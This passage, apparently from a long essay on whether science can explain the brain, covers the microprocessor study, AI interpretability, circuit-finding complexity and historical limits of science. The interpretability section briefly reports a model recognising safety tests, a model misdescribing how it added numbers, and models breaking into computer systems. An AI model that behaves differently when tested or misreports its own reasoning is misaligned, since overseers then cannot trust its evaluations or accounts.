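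Jonas and Kording chose a chip because, as Jonas told Science News in *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*, "unlike anything in biology, we understand it on every level". The chip reads an instruction from memory, such as an order to add two numbers. It decodes the instruction, which switches on the adding circuit, then stores the result and reads the next instruction. The adding circuit consists of smaller adders for single binary digits. Each of these is built from logic gates, and each gate is built from transistors. Jonas and Kording wanted to know whether standard neuroscience methods would lead to this description.

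They first disabled the transistors one at a time, by forcing each to stay on, and checked whether the chip could still draw the first picture of each of three games. Disabling any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games from starting. Another 200 each stopped two games, and 186 each stopped only one. The rest made no difference. No transistor is specific to one game, though a neuroscientist who treated the chip like a brain might conclude from these results that some of the 186 were *Donkey Kong* transistors. The transistors carry out simple operations such as addition, and a fault in one of them will stop only one game if the other two happen not to need that operation while they start.

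The other methods also found patterns, many of them similar to those in brain data:

| Method | What it found | What it missed or got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting transistors by their connections | Several types of transistor | The chip has one physical type |
| Comparing each transistor's activity with the brightness of the latest pixel | A few transistors with strong preferences | The five examples shown do not directly control brightness |
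| Averaging activity over regions | Rhythms like those of a brain | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
| Testing whether activity in one region predicts activity in another | Some real influences between regions | It missed an obvious one in *Pitfall* |
| Reducing the activity of all the transistors to six shared patterns | Patterns that follow the chip's clock and its switching between reading and writing | How the chip carries out an instruction |

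Jonas and Kording concluded that more data would not have helped. They already had all the data, and the methods still had not revealed the instruction cycle or the adder.

Brains differ from chips, and Jonas and Kording agree that people should be careful about generalizing from one to the other. A neuron is noisy and has far more inputs than a transistor. The chip is easier to study in some ways, since it has only a few thousand parts and always does the same thing from the same starting point. Other differences may make it a poor subject for these methods. Engineers designed the 6502 to be small and cheap, so a single fault often stops the whole chip, whereas a brain usually keeps working after losing a neuron. Neurons with related jobs also tend to be close together, so an average over a brain region may be more informative than an average over part of a chip. Jonas and Kording reply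 that neurons in the same area may be less alike than they seem, because researchers who look closely at one area often find a great variety of responses.

Another objection is that starting a video game is a bad experiment, because it uses most of the chip at once. If the chip had just repeated one sum, the effects of disabling transistors would have been much easier to interpret. Jonas and Kording accept this, but say it is extremely difficult to find a task that uses only one function of a brain.

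Stanford's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* raises a different problem. An engineer can explain the chip as a hierarchy of modules, but nobody knows whether a similar hierarchy could summarize a brain. If not, the brain could be harder to understand than the chip even with much better methods.

The study is more convincing as a criticism of methods than as evidence of a limit on understanding. Jonas and Kording blame neuroscientists' current approaches and don't claim that neuroscientists could never understand a microprocessor. Someone who knew that computers contain adders could have looked for one in the wiring and found it. In Marr's terms, it helps to know what problem a circuit solves before examining its parts. The chip also supports the case for copying a brain without understanding it, because the wiring map was enough to build a copy that runs the games. But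 the people who made the copy already knew exactly what a transistor does, and neuroscientists don't yet know that about a neuron.

### Artificial neural networks

Interpretability researchers try to explain how a trained artificial neural network produces its outputs. They have much fuller access to the network than neuroscientists have to a brain. They can read every weight, switch off any unit, and run the network again on exactly the same input.

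Researchers have sometimes fully explained small networks. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues explained a network that had learned to add numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. This is like telling the time on a clock with 113 hours, where 20 hours after 100 o'clock is 7 o'clock. The network had learned to represent each number as an angle around a circle. To add two angles, it used rules from school trigonometry that nobody had programmed into it, such as cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y. When the researchers deleted the activity that played no part in this explanation, the network still gave the right answers. The researchers had found a general principle and an account of the mechanism, and they could use both to predict what the network would do.

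Large language models have been much harder. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes how researchers first hoped to find one neuron for each concept, such as cats, but each neuron seemed to represent several unrelated things. In 2023, researchers had more success with combinations of neurons. Two neurons firing together might mean "cat", while one of them firing with a third might mean "chair". They then trained smaller networks to find millions of these combinations, called features. By 2025, much of the optimism had gone. Different teams found different features in the same model, and a feature that seemed to mean "God" might also respond to text unrelated to religion. Simpler methods generally worked better than features for practical tasks such as detecting lies.

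Researchers can still explain parts of what a large model does. In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One set of features estimated the rough size of the answer, while another computed its last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. Together they gave 95. When asked how it had done the sum, the model instead described the school method of carrying the 1. The researchers' tools gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even those explanations covered only part of the mechanism.

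In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that artificial neurons are easier to understand than people had thought. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped to publish some of the early evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts together. He now thinks that he and others misread it. One neuron, for example, first learned to detect the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think it had two unrelated jobs. In a preliminary check of the language model Qwen3-32B, he counted each neuron's positive and negative activity separately and estimated that about 90 percent of neurons had one main job and another 7 percent had two related ones. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7 percent of a model's neurons interpretable.

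The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz calls this good work in *I Can See Everything*, but points out that the 1.7 and 90 percent figures are not directly comparable. He thinks some tasks will be easier than people expected, but that researchers are not about to solve interpretability. The microprocessor study suggests another reason for caution, because Jonas and Kording also found transistors with clear preferences but learned little from them about how the chip works. Descriptions of what activates each neuron in a language model are more useful if they are accurate, but there are millions of them, and they don't explain how the neurons work together. Cammarata recognizes this and also studies the circuits that connect the neurons.

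Two of the largest research teams stopped making a complete explanation their main goal. In December 2025, Nanda, Lewis Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind wrote in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that they had moved from ambitious reverse engineering to problems they could solve directly. In a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda gave the example of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which could often identify safety tests as tests. Without needing a theory of the whole model, Anthropic's researchers found activity connected with this ability and suppressed it to see whether the model would behave worse.

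A year later, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) described a similar change at Anthropic. Lindsey's team had tried to divide a network into understandable components and describe how these produce everything it does. This proved difficult, and the team now concentrates on work that should help with AI safety immediately or within about 18 months. It has had more success with tools that translate a model's internal activity into ordinary text. Anthropic uses monitors based on such tools, although Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be its main defense.

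Some of Lindsey's reasons concern urgency rather than difficulty. Newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who only read what a model writes may miss something important. Anthropic also has to investigate cases where its models broke into real computer systems. The change of plan shows that seeking a complete explanation was too slow to be useful for these purposes, but it doesn't rule out ever finding one. It is still discouraging for anyone who expects to explain the human brain soon, because neuroscientists have much poorer access to a much larger system.

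A shorter explanation may exist at another level. In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (2019), Kording and Timothy Lillicrap pointed out that a programmer can define a network that learns to recognize objects in fewer than 100 lines of code, but the trained network has millions of weights. The code is much easier to understand than the weights. They suggested that the rules by which a brain develops and learns may likewise be easier to understand than the finished brain. This is close to Kurzweil's argument from the size of the genome. Knowing these rules would give people general principles, and perhaps all an engineer needs to know, but it would not explain how any one brain decides what to say.

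### Turing's challenge

In the 1950 paper that proposed his child machine, Turing described a program he had written for the Manchester computer. It used only 1,000 units of storage and, when given a sixteen-digit number, replied with another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from these replies to predict the program's reply to a number they had not tried.

Trying all of the roughly 10¹⁶ possible numbers, at two seconds each, would take more than 600 million years. In the thousand years that Turing allowed, an investigator could collect about 16 billion replies, or one for every 630,000 possible numbers. Guessing the program would be no easier. If each unit of storage held one binary digit, there would be 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰¹, possible contents.

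Turing was answering the argument that humans cannot be machines because no complete set of laws describes their behavior, not estimating how long brain science would take. He replied that nobody could ever have searched enough to know that there are no such laws, and he used his program as an example of a system that certainly follows laws an observer may never find.

Thwaites, Soltan and colleagues (2017) turned this into an argument about the brain in *The difficult legacy of Turing's wager*. They reasoned that if a thousand years is not enough to work out one small program from its replies, a complete mathematical description of the brain must take even longer, because the brain has far more inputs and processes them in far more complicated ways. They acknowledged that neuroscientists can rule out many possible equations by measuring activity inside the brain, but thought so many remained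 that better scanners and faster computers would make little difference.

That underestimates how much easier the problem becomes when an investigator can look inside the system. Someone who could read the Manchester computer's storage would need only 1,000 readings to identify one program out of 10³⁰¹, because each reading halves the remaining possibilities. Copying the program out at the speed Turing wrote programs would take a day. Koch's estimate of 10 million years also underestimated the effect of looking inside.

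Opening a brain is harder, because nobody has a list of which physical details to read. Thwaites and colleagues also make the better point that somebody has to think of the right equations before anyone can test them. Scientists have proposed few for abilities such as recognizing faces or understanding language. The most requested search terms in the *Kymata Atlas*, a University of Cambridge database of equations for the brain, include "morality", "consciousness" and "ego", for which nobody has an equation.

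The investigator might also not understand the program after reading it. Anyone with a copy could predict every reply by running it. But if Turing had written something like a good cipher, there might be no simpler description of what it did than the program itself.

### Why finding a circuit can be hard

Someone with a complete description of a network may still want to know which neurons produce a particular behavior. In "An algorithmic barrier to neural circuit understanding" (2019), Venkatakrishnan Ramaswamy asked how hard it is to find a small set of neurons that can produce the behavior with all the others switched off. "The PSPACE-hardness of understanding neural circuits" (2020) explains his main result, that this problem is NP-hard. A method that solved every case quickly would also give quick solutions to thousands of other hard problems, and most computer scientists believe no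 such method exists.

The difficulty comes from the number of possible sets. The worm's 302 neurons contain about 1.5 × 10¹⁸ different sets of ten. Testing them all at a thousand sets a second would take almost 50 million years. Switching off the neurons one by one is not enough, because two neurons may be able to stand in for each other. In that case neither seems to matter until both are off.

*The PSPACE-hardness of understanding neural circuits* goes further and shows that even predicting what a circuit will do can be extremely hard. Neurons can form loops, so a circuit's next state depends on its last one, and it may go through an enormous number of states before it produces an output. A few hundred on-or-off neurons could work as a 50-digit binary counter. If it counted a thousand times a second, it would take about 36,000 years to reach its highest number, and a step-by-step computer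 simulation would need just as many steps.

In a paper for the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations, Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham studied the same kind of problem in artificial networks without loops. They defined many of the questions that interpretability researchers ask, such as which units are enough to produce a certain output or which ones the network cannot do without. Many of these questions also turned out to be intractable, often even when an approximate answer would do. But Adolfi and colleagues found fast methods for some more modest questions.

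For example, a researcher could accept any set of neurons from which no single one can be removed without losing the behavior, even if a smaller set exists. She could switch off one neuron at a time, leaving it off if the behavior persisted, and repeat this with the remaining neurons until she could remove no more. For 302 neurons, this would take at most about 46,000 tests. Testing the neurons in a different order might give a different set, but either set would be a real mechanism for the behavior.

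There are other reasons to think real brains may be easier to understand than these results suggest. The proofs concern the worst case, so they show only that no fast method is likely to work on every possible circuit, including ones nobody would find in an animal. An animal has to react within seconds, so its brain cannot rely on a counter that runs for 36,000 years. A computer can also simulate a second of brain activity in a limited number of steps, and evolution probably favors modular designs. The theorem against learning human-like intelligence from data had a similar weakness.

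This doesn't prove that brains are among the easy cases. Brains keep working when neurons die, which suggests that many different sets of neurons can often produce the same behavior. If so, a researcher could quickly find one such set and still be far from knowing how the animal normally produces the behavior.

### Simple tasks and small samples

Neuroscientists usually record a few hundred neurons out of millions, yet they often find simple patterns in the data. In *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015), Peiran Gao and Surya Ganguli argued that the patterns are simple partly because the experimental tasks are simple.

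Suppose a monkey reaches for targets in different directions, and each reach lasts 600 milliseconds. If the activity of its neurons stays much the same when the direction changes by less than 45 degrees, only about 8 directions produce clearly different activity. If the activity also changes little within 100 milliseconds, each reach has about 6 distinct moments. That makes about 8 × 6, or 48, combinations of direction and moment, so the average activity of the whole population can vary in at most about 48 independent ways, however many neurons take part.

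In general, the limit is roughly (L₁/λ₁) × (L₂/λ₂) × ..., with one factor for each quantity that varies in the task. L is the quantity's range, and λ is how far it has to change before the neurons respond differently. If the activity is spread widely over the population, a random sample of neurons will contain nearly all of these patterns. The sample has to grow with the complexity of the task, but hardly at all with the size of the brain. A few hundred neurons could therefore be enough for the reaching task, even if millions take part.

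This is a good reason to think that scientists can learn something without recording every neuron. But if a task depends mostly on a few neurons, a random sample will probably miss them. The simplicity may also reveal more about the task than about the brain. A conversation varies in far more ways than a reaching movement, so the limit would be much higher and a small sample might no longer be enough. Finding the shared patterns is also only a beginning, since Jonas and Kording found six of them in the microprocessor without learning how it computes.

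Gao and Ganguli also asked what it would mean to understand a network when nothing about it is hidden. They borrowed a standard from Feynman, who thought a physicist understands an equation when she can tell how its solutions will behave without solving it. By this standard, someone understands a network if they can predict something about its behavior without simulating it in detail. Nanda and colleagues' account of the network that adds on a clock meets this standard, since it explains why the network gives the right answer for any pair of numbers. Gao and Ganguli's 2015 paper, *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience*, reported that nobody had a comparable understanding of networks that could solve complex problems.

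### Prediction without explanation

Bonini's paradox, which John Dutton and William Starbuck described in 1971, is that the more complete a model of a complex system is, the harder it is to understand. It is named after Charles Bonini, who published a computer simulation of a company in 1963. A model that included everything would be as difficult to understand as the system itself. The fly brain model, for example, is simple enough to describe in a few lines. Adding neuropeptides should make it more accurate, but would also make it harder to see why it behaves as it does.

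The paradox describes a tendency, and it has exceptions. Johannes Kepler's theory that planets move in ellipses predicted their positions better than the older systems of circles upon circles, and it was also simpler. A more complete model of the brain could also be simpler if somebody found the right idea.

So far, the best predictive models of the brain have not produced such an idea. The network that Wang, Tolias and colleagues trained on recordings from the mouse visual cortex can predict responses even to moving dots and other patterns unlike the films it learned from. With a little extra data, it works for new mice. It can also help predict a neuron's anatomical type from the neuron's activity. But the network is itself a large set of weights, and its accuracy does not explain why a neuron responds more strongly to one picture than to another.

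Scientists can still use such a model to look for explanations. In 2019, Edgar Walker, Tolias and colleagues used an earlier model to design the picture that should excite each neuron most, then showed the pictures to the mice. The neurons responded strongly, but many of the pictures had corners and checkerboard patterns rather than the simple edges that textbooks describe. In 2025, Zhuokun Ding and colleagues combined the newer model with a map of the same tissue and found that neurons which respond to similar features are more likely to connect, a general principle that they could state in a sentence. Nobody fully understands the model they used to find it, but they could test it with far more pictures than they could show a mouse.

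## How past claims that nature is too complex for science have fared

Claims that some part of nature will always be beyond science have a mixed record. People once said this about the stars and about living things, and were wrong, but some similar claims have held up for decades. Some people now say it about the human brain, because the worm's wiring diagram has explained so little. Critics often reply by citing the claims that failed, but the claim about the brain could instead resemble the ones that have held up.

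### The chemistry of the stars

In 1835 the French philosopher Auguste Comte argued in *Cours de philosophie positive* that astronomers could learn the shapes, distances, sizes and motions of stars, but never their chemical composition. He reasoned that people can observe stars only by sight, so he ruled out any question that could not ultimately be answered by looking. He also expected the stars' average temperatures to stay unknown, because these depend on each star's interior and on how its atmosphere absorbs heat.

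Comte knew that predictions like this were risky. He wrote that it would be rash to fix the exact limits of any science, since people who know no mathematics cannot see how anyone could measure the distance to a planet, and people who know a little accept that but deny that anyone could weigh the Sun. He therefore proposed that astronomers will sooner or later answer any question that clearly comes down to visual observation, should give up any that clearly needs another kind of observation, and should suspend judgment when neither is clear.

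Comte was right that astronomers would have to rely on light, but he underestimated how much they could learn from it. Hot sodium gives off yellow light at two wavelengths, and cooler sodium vapor absorbs the same two wavelengths from light passing through it. In 1859 the physicist Gustav Kirchhoff matched these wavelengths to two dark lines in the spectrum of sunlight and deduced that the Sun contains sodium. *Auguste Comte's Blunder* (Hearnshaw, 2010) recounts that he went on to find iron, calcium, magnesium, nickel and chromium in the Sun. By 1864 William Huggins and William Miller had described the spectra of some 50 stars. They reported nine elements in the star Aldebaran, although four of these were mistakes.

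By his own rule, Comte should have suspended judgment on the composition of stars. Joseph Fraunhofer had already published a clue. He had studied dark spectral lines in 1814 and found that the spectra of Sirius and Betelgeuse differed. Hearnshaw thinks Comte had not read Fraunhofer.

Finding out what stars are made of took much longer than proving that it was possible. Detecting iron in a star does not reveal how much iron is there. To measure that, astronomers needed quantum theory, a theory of how heat strips electrons from atoms, and laboratory measurements of thousands of spectral lines. In 1925 Cecilia Payne found that stars contain far more hydrogen and helium than anything else. The astronomer Henry Norris Russell advised her to call the hydrogen result "almost certainly not real", but reached her conclusion himself four years later. Full analyses of stars' composition came only in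 the 1940s, about a century after Comte wrote.

### Living matter

Vitalists held that living things contain or obey something that physics and chemistry cannot account for. Immanuel Kant made a related but more careful claim in *Critique of Judgment* (1790). He thought it absurd to hope that another Newton would explain how even a blade of grass arises from natural laws that no intention had arranged, because people cannot make sense of an organism without thinking of its parts as having purposes. But he also thought it presumptuous to rule out a hidden mechanism in nature that produces organisms without any intention. He attributed this limit to the human mind, as McGinn later did for consciousness.

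In 1859 Charles Darwin gave the kind of explanation Kant had ruled out. If organisms vary, inherit their variations and leave different numbers of offspring, their parts can come to serve purposes that nobody intended. The biologist Ernst Haeckel called Darwin the Newton whom Kant had thought impossible. A defender of Kant could reply that Darwin had explained where grasses came from but not how a seed grows into grass.

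The physicist Lord Kelvin raised that second problem in 1892. He wrote that the influence of life on matter was "infinitely beyond the range of any scientific inquiry hitherto entered on". His examples were the free will with which people move their bodies and the growth of generation after generation of plants from a single seed. He thought that chance collisions of atoms could never produce either. According to Thompson's biography, *The Life of William Thomson Baron Kelvin of Largs* (1910), Kelvin rejected the older idea that a vital force supplies the body with energy. He accepted that food and breathing do that, and that the body obeys the laws of mechanics and chemistry. He thought only the direction of these processes needed something more.

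No single discovery overturned vitalism. Friedrich Wöhler often gets the credit because in 1828 he made urea, a component of urine, without a living thing, but Kelvin was still defending a kind of vitalism in 1892. In 1897 Eduard Buchner found that juice pressed from yeast could ferment sugar without living cells, which Louis Pasteur had thought fermentation required. In 1953 James Watson and Francis Crick worked out the structure of DNA and saw that a cell could copy it because each of its two strands determines the other. Over the next thirteen years, biologists learned how cells use the sequence of DNA to make proteins. Chemistry could therefore direct the growth of a plant from a seed, which Kelvin had thought atoms could not do. Philosophers still argue about free will, his other example.

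### How proteins fold

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what it does. If a chemist unfolds a small protein and then restores normal conditions, it will often fold up again by itself within seconds. In a 1969 talk, the molecular biologist Cyrus Levinthal (1969), in *How to Fold Graciously*, showed why this is surprising:

1. A chain of 150 amino acids has about 450 angles that can vary, of which 300 are rotations.
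2. If each angle is specified to about a tenth of a radian, or 6 degrees, the chain has 10³⁰⁰ possible shapes.
3. A protein that folds in a few seconds has time to try about 10⁸ of them at most.

Ten settings for each of the 300 rotations would give 10³⁰⁰ shapes. Steps of a tenth of a radian would give 63 settings per rotation and about 10⁵³⁹ shapes, so Levinthal's figure was, if anything, too low. In an example from the chemist Martin Karplus (1997), a chain of 100 amino acids has 10⁷⁰ shapes and needs 10⁻¹¹ seconds to try each one, so trying them all would take about 10⁵² years.

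Levinthal concluded that proteins do not search at random, rather than that folding was beyond science. He suggested that neighboring parts of the chain quickly form small stable structures that guide the rest. *Levinthal's paradox* (Zwanzig, Szabo and Bagchi, 1992) analyzed a simple model in which wrong local positions have slightly more energy than right ones. An energy difference of a few times the typical energy of random thermal motion was enough to shorten the folding time to a realistic length.

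Dice illustrate why a small bias helps so much. Rolling 100 dice together until they all show six takes about 10⁷⁸ rolls, but keeping each six and rerolling only the others takes about 29. A protein tends to stay longer in correct positions, though it does not lock them in place like the dice. Koch's estimate of 10 million years for understanding a piece of the brain also came from counting possibilities. Such a count can rule out blind search, but it is little help in estimating how long a guided search will take.

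Predicting a protein's shape is a different problem from the folding itself. Since 1994, teams in a contest called CASP have tried to predict structures that experimenters have worked out but not yet published. In 2020, AlphaFold 2, an AI system from DeepMind, predicted the backbone of a typical protein in the contest to within about 1 ångström, less than the width of an atom. The next best team's error was almost three times as large.

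AlphaFold 2 was trained on about 170,000 known protein structures. It compares a protein's sequence with those of related proteins in other species. If two positions tend to change together, they are probably in contact in the folded protein, because a change in one often has to compensate for a change in the other. The network uses these clues, along with patterns from the known structures, to place the atoms, and then refines its answer several times. By 2022 DeepMind and its partners had published predictions for more than 200 million proteins. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper received half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for this work.

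In 1998, theorists proved that finding a protein's lowest-energy shape is NP-hard in simplified models, like the problem of finding the smallest set of neurons behind a behavior. The proof is still valid, but it concerns the hardest possible proteins, and AlphaFold mostly predicts the shapes of proteins that evolution selected partly because they fold reliably.

AlphaFold predicts a protein's final shape but not how the protein folds into it. In 2022 Carlos Outeiral, Daniel Nissley and Charlotte Deane tested whether the intermediate steps of several structure-prediction programs matched what experimenters knew about real folding. The programs did worse than a trivial rule based on features such as the length of the chain. Simulations that follow every atom are more informative, and in 2011 a team at D. E. Shaw Research used them to fold 12 small proteins on a specially built supercomputer.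 Larger proteins are harder to simulate because many fold too slowly or need help from other proteins in the cell. Some proteins also have several shapes or no fixed shape.

Protein structure is therefore a mixed case. Biologists got most of the predictions they wanted without a full explanation, as neuroscientists have begun to do with the mouse visual cortex. But AlphaFold learned from 170,000 protein structures that experimenters had spent half a century solving, and nobody has a similar collection of brains that are already understood.

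### Weather and arithmetic

The meteorologist Edward Lorenz discovered one of the best-known limits that have held. In the early 1960s he restarted a simple computer model of the weather from a printout that gave one number as 0.506 instead of 0.506127. The new run followed the old one for a while, then diverged completely.

Exponential error growth alone would not set a fixed limit on forecasts. If errors doubled every two days, halving the initial error would always add two days of useful forecast, so forecasters could keep looking further ahead by measuring more precisely. In 1969 Lorenz argued that the real atmosphere is harder to predict, because it contains motions of many sizes and errors grow faster in the small ones. Suppose an error takes five days to spread to the largest weather systems from those half their size. In a standard account of turbulence, each doubling in size takes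 about 63 percent as long as the next one. The total time for an error to reach the largest systems is then 5 + 3.15 + 1.98 + ... days, which never exceeds about 13.5 days, however small the original error was.

With the values he chose, Lorenz estimated that forecasters could predict individual cumulus clouds about an hour ahead, ordinary weather systems a few days ahead and the largest patterns a few weeks ahead. In 2019, when forecasts were useful for about ten days, Fuqing Zhang and colleagues used much better models and put the limit for day-to-day weather outside the tropics at about two weeks.

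AI weather models have raised doubts about the two-week figure. In 2025 Trent Vonich and Gregory Hakim adjusted the starting conditions of GraphCast, a model from Google DeepMind, to make its forecasts as accurate as possible. The average error at ten days fell by 86 percent, and the forecasts remained useful for more than 30 days. But they found those starting conditions using records of the later weather, which a forecaster would not have. When they gave the same conditions to another AI model, Pangu-Weather, the error fell by at most 21 percent, so some of the adjustments probably made up for faults in GraphCast. In 2023 Tobias Selz and George Craig found that tiny errors grow more slowly in Pangu-Weather than in the atmosphere. A model with that defect would make the weather look more predictable than it is. The two-week figure may need revision, but these experiments have not overturned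 Lorenz's limit.

Gödel's theorem is more secure because it does not depend on measurements, but it rules out less than people often suppose. Any one formal system leaves some truths about whole numbers unproved, though a stronger system can prove a statement that a weaker one cannot.

People can still understand the subjects these two limits apply to. Meteorologists can explain why storms form and predict that July will be warmer than January. Mathematicians have proved thousands of new theorems about whole numbers since 1931.

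### Ignorabimus

In 1872 Emil du Bois-Reymond, a German physiologist who had pioneered the study of electricity in nerves, gave a lecture on the limits of science. He firmly opposed vitalism, but he thought that people would never know what matter and force ultimately are, or how matter gives rise to consciousness. He argued that even someone who knew the position and motion of every atom in a brain would not see why those motions should come with a feeling of pain or the smell of a rose. He ended the lecture with the Latin word *ignorabimus*, "we shall not know".

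In 1880 he expanded this into a list of seven riddles. He thought three could never be solved: the nature of matter and force, the origin of motion, and the origin of simple sensations. He considered three others difficult but solvable: the origin of life, the apparent purposefulness of nature, and rational thought together with the origin of language. He was undecided about free will. Although he was a pessimist about the mind, he therefore expected science to explain thinking, provided that the existence of sensation was assumed.

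The mathematician David Hilbert set out to contradict du Bois-Reymond. He told a congress in Paris in 1900 that there was no *ignorabimus* in mathematics, and he extended this to natural science in a 1930 speech in Königsberg that ended with the words "We must know, we will know." His example in that speech was Comte, who he said had tried to name an insoluble problem and failed because insoluble problems do not exist.

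Gödel had announced his first incompleteness result at a conference in the same city the day before. It ended Hilbert's hope for a single system in which mathematicians could prove every truth. But Hilbert had also said in 1900 that a proof of impossibility settles a question. One of the problems he set in Paris that year was to find a procedure that decides whether any given polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients has a solution in whole numbers. In 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich completed a proof that no such procedure exists, which settled the problem by Hilbert's standard.

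Du Bois-Reymond argued that science could never explain consciousness, but he did not prove it. Some philosophers find his argument compelling, while others think it rests on a failure of imagination. After more than 150 years, nobody has turned it into a proof or refuted it to general satisfaction.

### Proven limits and missing methods

The limits that have held up each rule out something specific for a known reason. Lorenz identified the process that ruins a forecast, and Gödel proved that a certain kind of system cannot exist. Comte and Kelvin mostly relied on their inability to think of a method. Comte did have an argument, but it tacitly assumed that light carries no chemical information. Kelvin asserted that no chance arrangement of atoms could do what a seed does, without a calculation to support it.

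People may be able to work around a scientific limit even when it is correct. In 1873 Ernst Abbe worked out that a light microscope cannot separate details closer than about λ/(2A), where λ is the wavelength of the light and A describes how wide a cone of light the lens collects. For green light and a very good lens, this is about 180 nanometers, too coarse to trace the thinnest nerve fibers. Abbe's formula still holds, but researchers get around it with expansion microscopy, which swells the tissue before it is imaged. When tissue is swollen twentyfold, details that were 9 nanometers apart end up 180 nanometers apart.

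Proofs can also rule out less than their readers think. In 1932 von Neumann published a proof that seemed to rule out any theory in which hidden variables determine the outcomes of quantum experiments. In 1952 David Bohm published such a theory, and John Bell later explained that von Neumann's proof relied on an assumption that a hidden-variable theory need not satisfy.

Most claims that the brain is beyond science resemble Comte's and Kelvin's more than Lorenz's. Chomsky's suspicion that the ordinary use of language is a mystery rests partly on how little progress people have made on it. Landgrebe and Smith point out that nobody has equations for a brain, but to conclude from this that nobody ever will is to reason as Kelvin did. The complexity brake does not rule anything out. The brain probably does have a limit on prediction like the weather's, but that would only stop people from predicting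 exactly what a particular person will say next month, not from explaining how people talk.

### Mystery and ignorance

The writer and AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), in *Mysterious Answers to Mysterious Questions*, drew a more general lesson from vitalism. He argued that a phenomenon can be mysterious to somebody but not in itself. If I don't know how my hand moves, that is a fact about my state of mind, not about my hand. The vitalists treated their own ignorance as a property of living matter and named it *élan vital*. They could not use this idea to predict even whether a moving hand gives off heat or absorbs it.

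Yudkowsky added that Kelvin seemed to enjoy not knowing. That is a little unfair, since Thompson reports that Kelvin objected to calling any physical phenomenon mysterious, because it only means "that you don't understand it". Kelvin had also written "hitherto entered on", which allows for a new kind of inquiry, though one reader replied on the page that "infinitely" leaves little room for one. Another reader noticed a tension in Yudkowsky's account: if making urea was a blow to vitalism, as he wrote, then vitalism must have predicted something, and was false rather than empty.

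Yudkowsky's argument works well against anyone who infers from their own bafflement that the brain must be special. It does not show that every mystery can be solved, because ignorance can be permanent even if it is only a fact about our minds. Kant and McGinn could accept everything Yudkowsky says about mystery and ignorance, since they already held that organisms and consciousness, respectively, may have natural explanations and that the obstacle lies in how people think. Answering them requires showing that people can overcome that obstacle, as Darwin did in Kant's case.

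### How much past successes prove

The argument from past success holds that people have often been wrong to declare a subject beyond science, so those who say it about the brain are probably wrong too. One weakness is that the examples are not a fair sample. Comte's claim is famous because it was wrong, and writers rarely tell stories about pessimists who turned out to be right. In 1775 the Paris Academy of Sciences announced that it would stop examining designs for perpetual motion machines and attempts to square the circle, trisect the angle or double the cube with ruler and compass. The academy was right about the three constructions before anyone could prove them impossible, when it had only a long history of failed attempts to go on. Mathematicians proved two of them impossible in 1837 and the third in 1882, and nobody has built a perpetual motion machine.

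A fairer test would use a list drawn up before anyone knew the results, such as Du Bois-Reymond's seven riddles. Of the three he called soluble, biologists have largely explained the apparent purposefulness of nature and made partial progress on the origin of life and on thought and language. None of the three he called insoluble has clearly been solved. Physicists do know much more about matter than they did in 1880, and some would say that his question about its ultimate nature was badly posed. Seven riddles are too few to conclude much from, but their record is less encouraging than the story of Comte.

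Past successes may also have been the easier cases, since scientists tend to solve the easier problems first. Comte thought that more complicated subjects can be investigated in more ways, but not in enough ways to make up for the added difficulty. He considered astronomy the simplest of the natural sciences. A star's light can reveal its composition because each element absorbs the same wavelengths everywhere in the universe. Nobody has found a comparable regularity that would let researchers tell what a group of neurons is doing. But heredity also looked hopelessly complicated until biologists found that all known organisms store hereditary information in the same few kinds of molecule, so how hard a problem looks beforehand is a poor guide to how hard it is to solve.

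Even if science will one day explain the brain, we can't tell from past cases when that will happen. It took 24 years to refute Comte and about a century to answer his question properly. Darwin published 69 years after Kant dismissed the idea of a Newton for a blade of grass, and Watson and Crick published 94 years after Darwin. AlphaFold 2 came 51 years after Levinthal's talk, and protein folding is still not fully understood. A theory of the brain by 2045 would have to be developed within 19 years. These cases are a good reply to people who say science will never understand the brain. Allen and Greaves, however, argued that understanding would come too late for Kurzweil's timetable, and several of these cases took long enough to fit their view.

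## Is research speeding up enough to matter?

A theory of the brain is more likely within 19 years if research is speeding up, but the evidence that it is speeding up is mixed. Economists find that each researcher contributes less to progress than researchers did fifty years ago. But neuroscientists can record far more neurons at once than they once could, and in 2026 AI began solving famous mathematical problems by the dozen.

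### More researchers for the same progress

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, treat the growth rate of a technology as the product of two numbers:

growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

Bloom and colleagues' main example is Moore's law. The number of transistors on a computer chip doubled about every two years from 1971 to 2014, a steady growth rate of about 35 percent a year, compounded continuously. They measured the effort behind it by adding up the research spending of 30 chip makers and 11 equipment makers, then dividing the total by the wages of highly educated workers. By 2014 this spending could pay for 18 times as many researchers as in 1971. Growth was no faster, so each researcher contributed an eighteenth as much to it, an average fall in productivity of 6.8 percent a year. The total fall ranges from 8-fold to 26-fold,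 depending on how much of each company's research counts as work on chips.

If the 1971 workforce counts as 1, growth that year was 1 × 35 percent, and in 2014 it was 18 × 1.94 percent, which is also 35 percent. Progress can therefore stay steady while each researcher achieves less, as long as the workforce grows enough. With the workforce of 1971 and the productivity of 2014, chip makers would have needed 36 years for each doubling.

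The 2017 working paper reports similar results elsewhere. Between 1970 and 2014, drug companies' research effort grew ninefold, while new drug approvals per unit of effort fell by a factor of five. Across the American economy, research productivity has fallen by a factor of 41 since the 1930s. There are exceptions, such as cotton, where research productivity rose slightly when Bloom and colleagues included research on pests and weeds.

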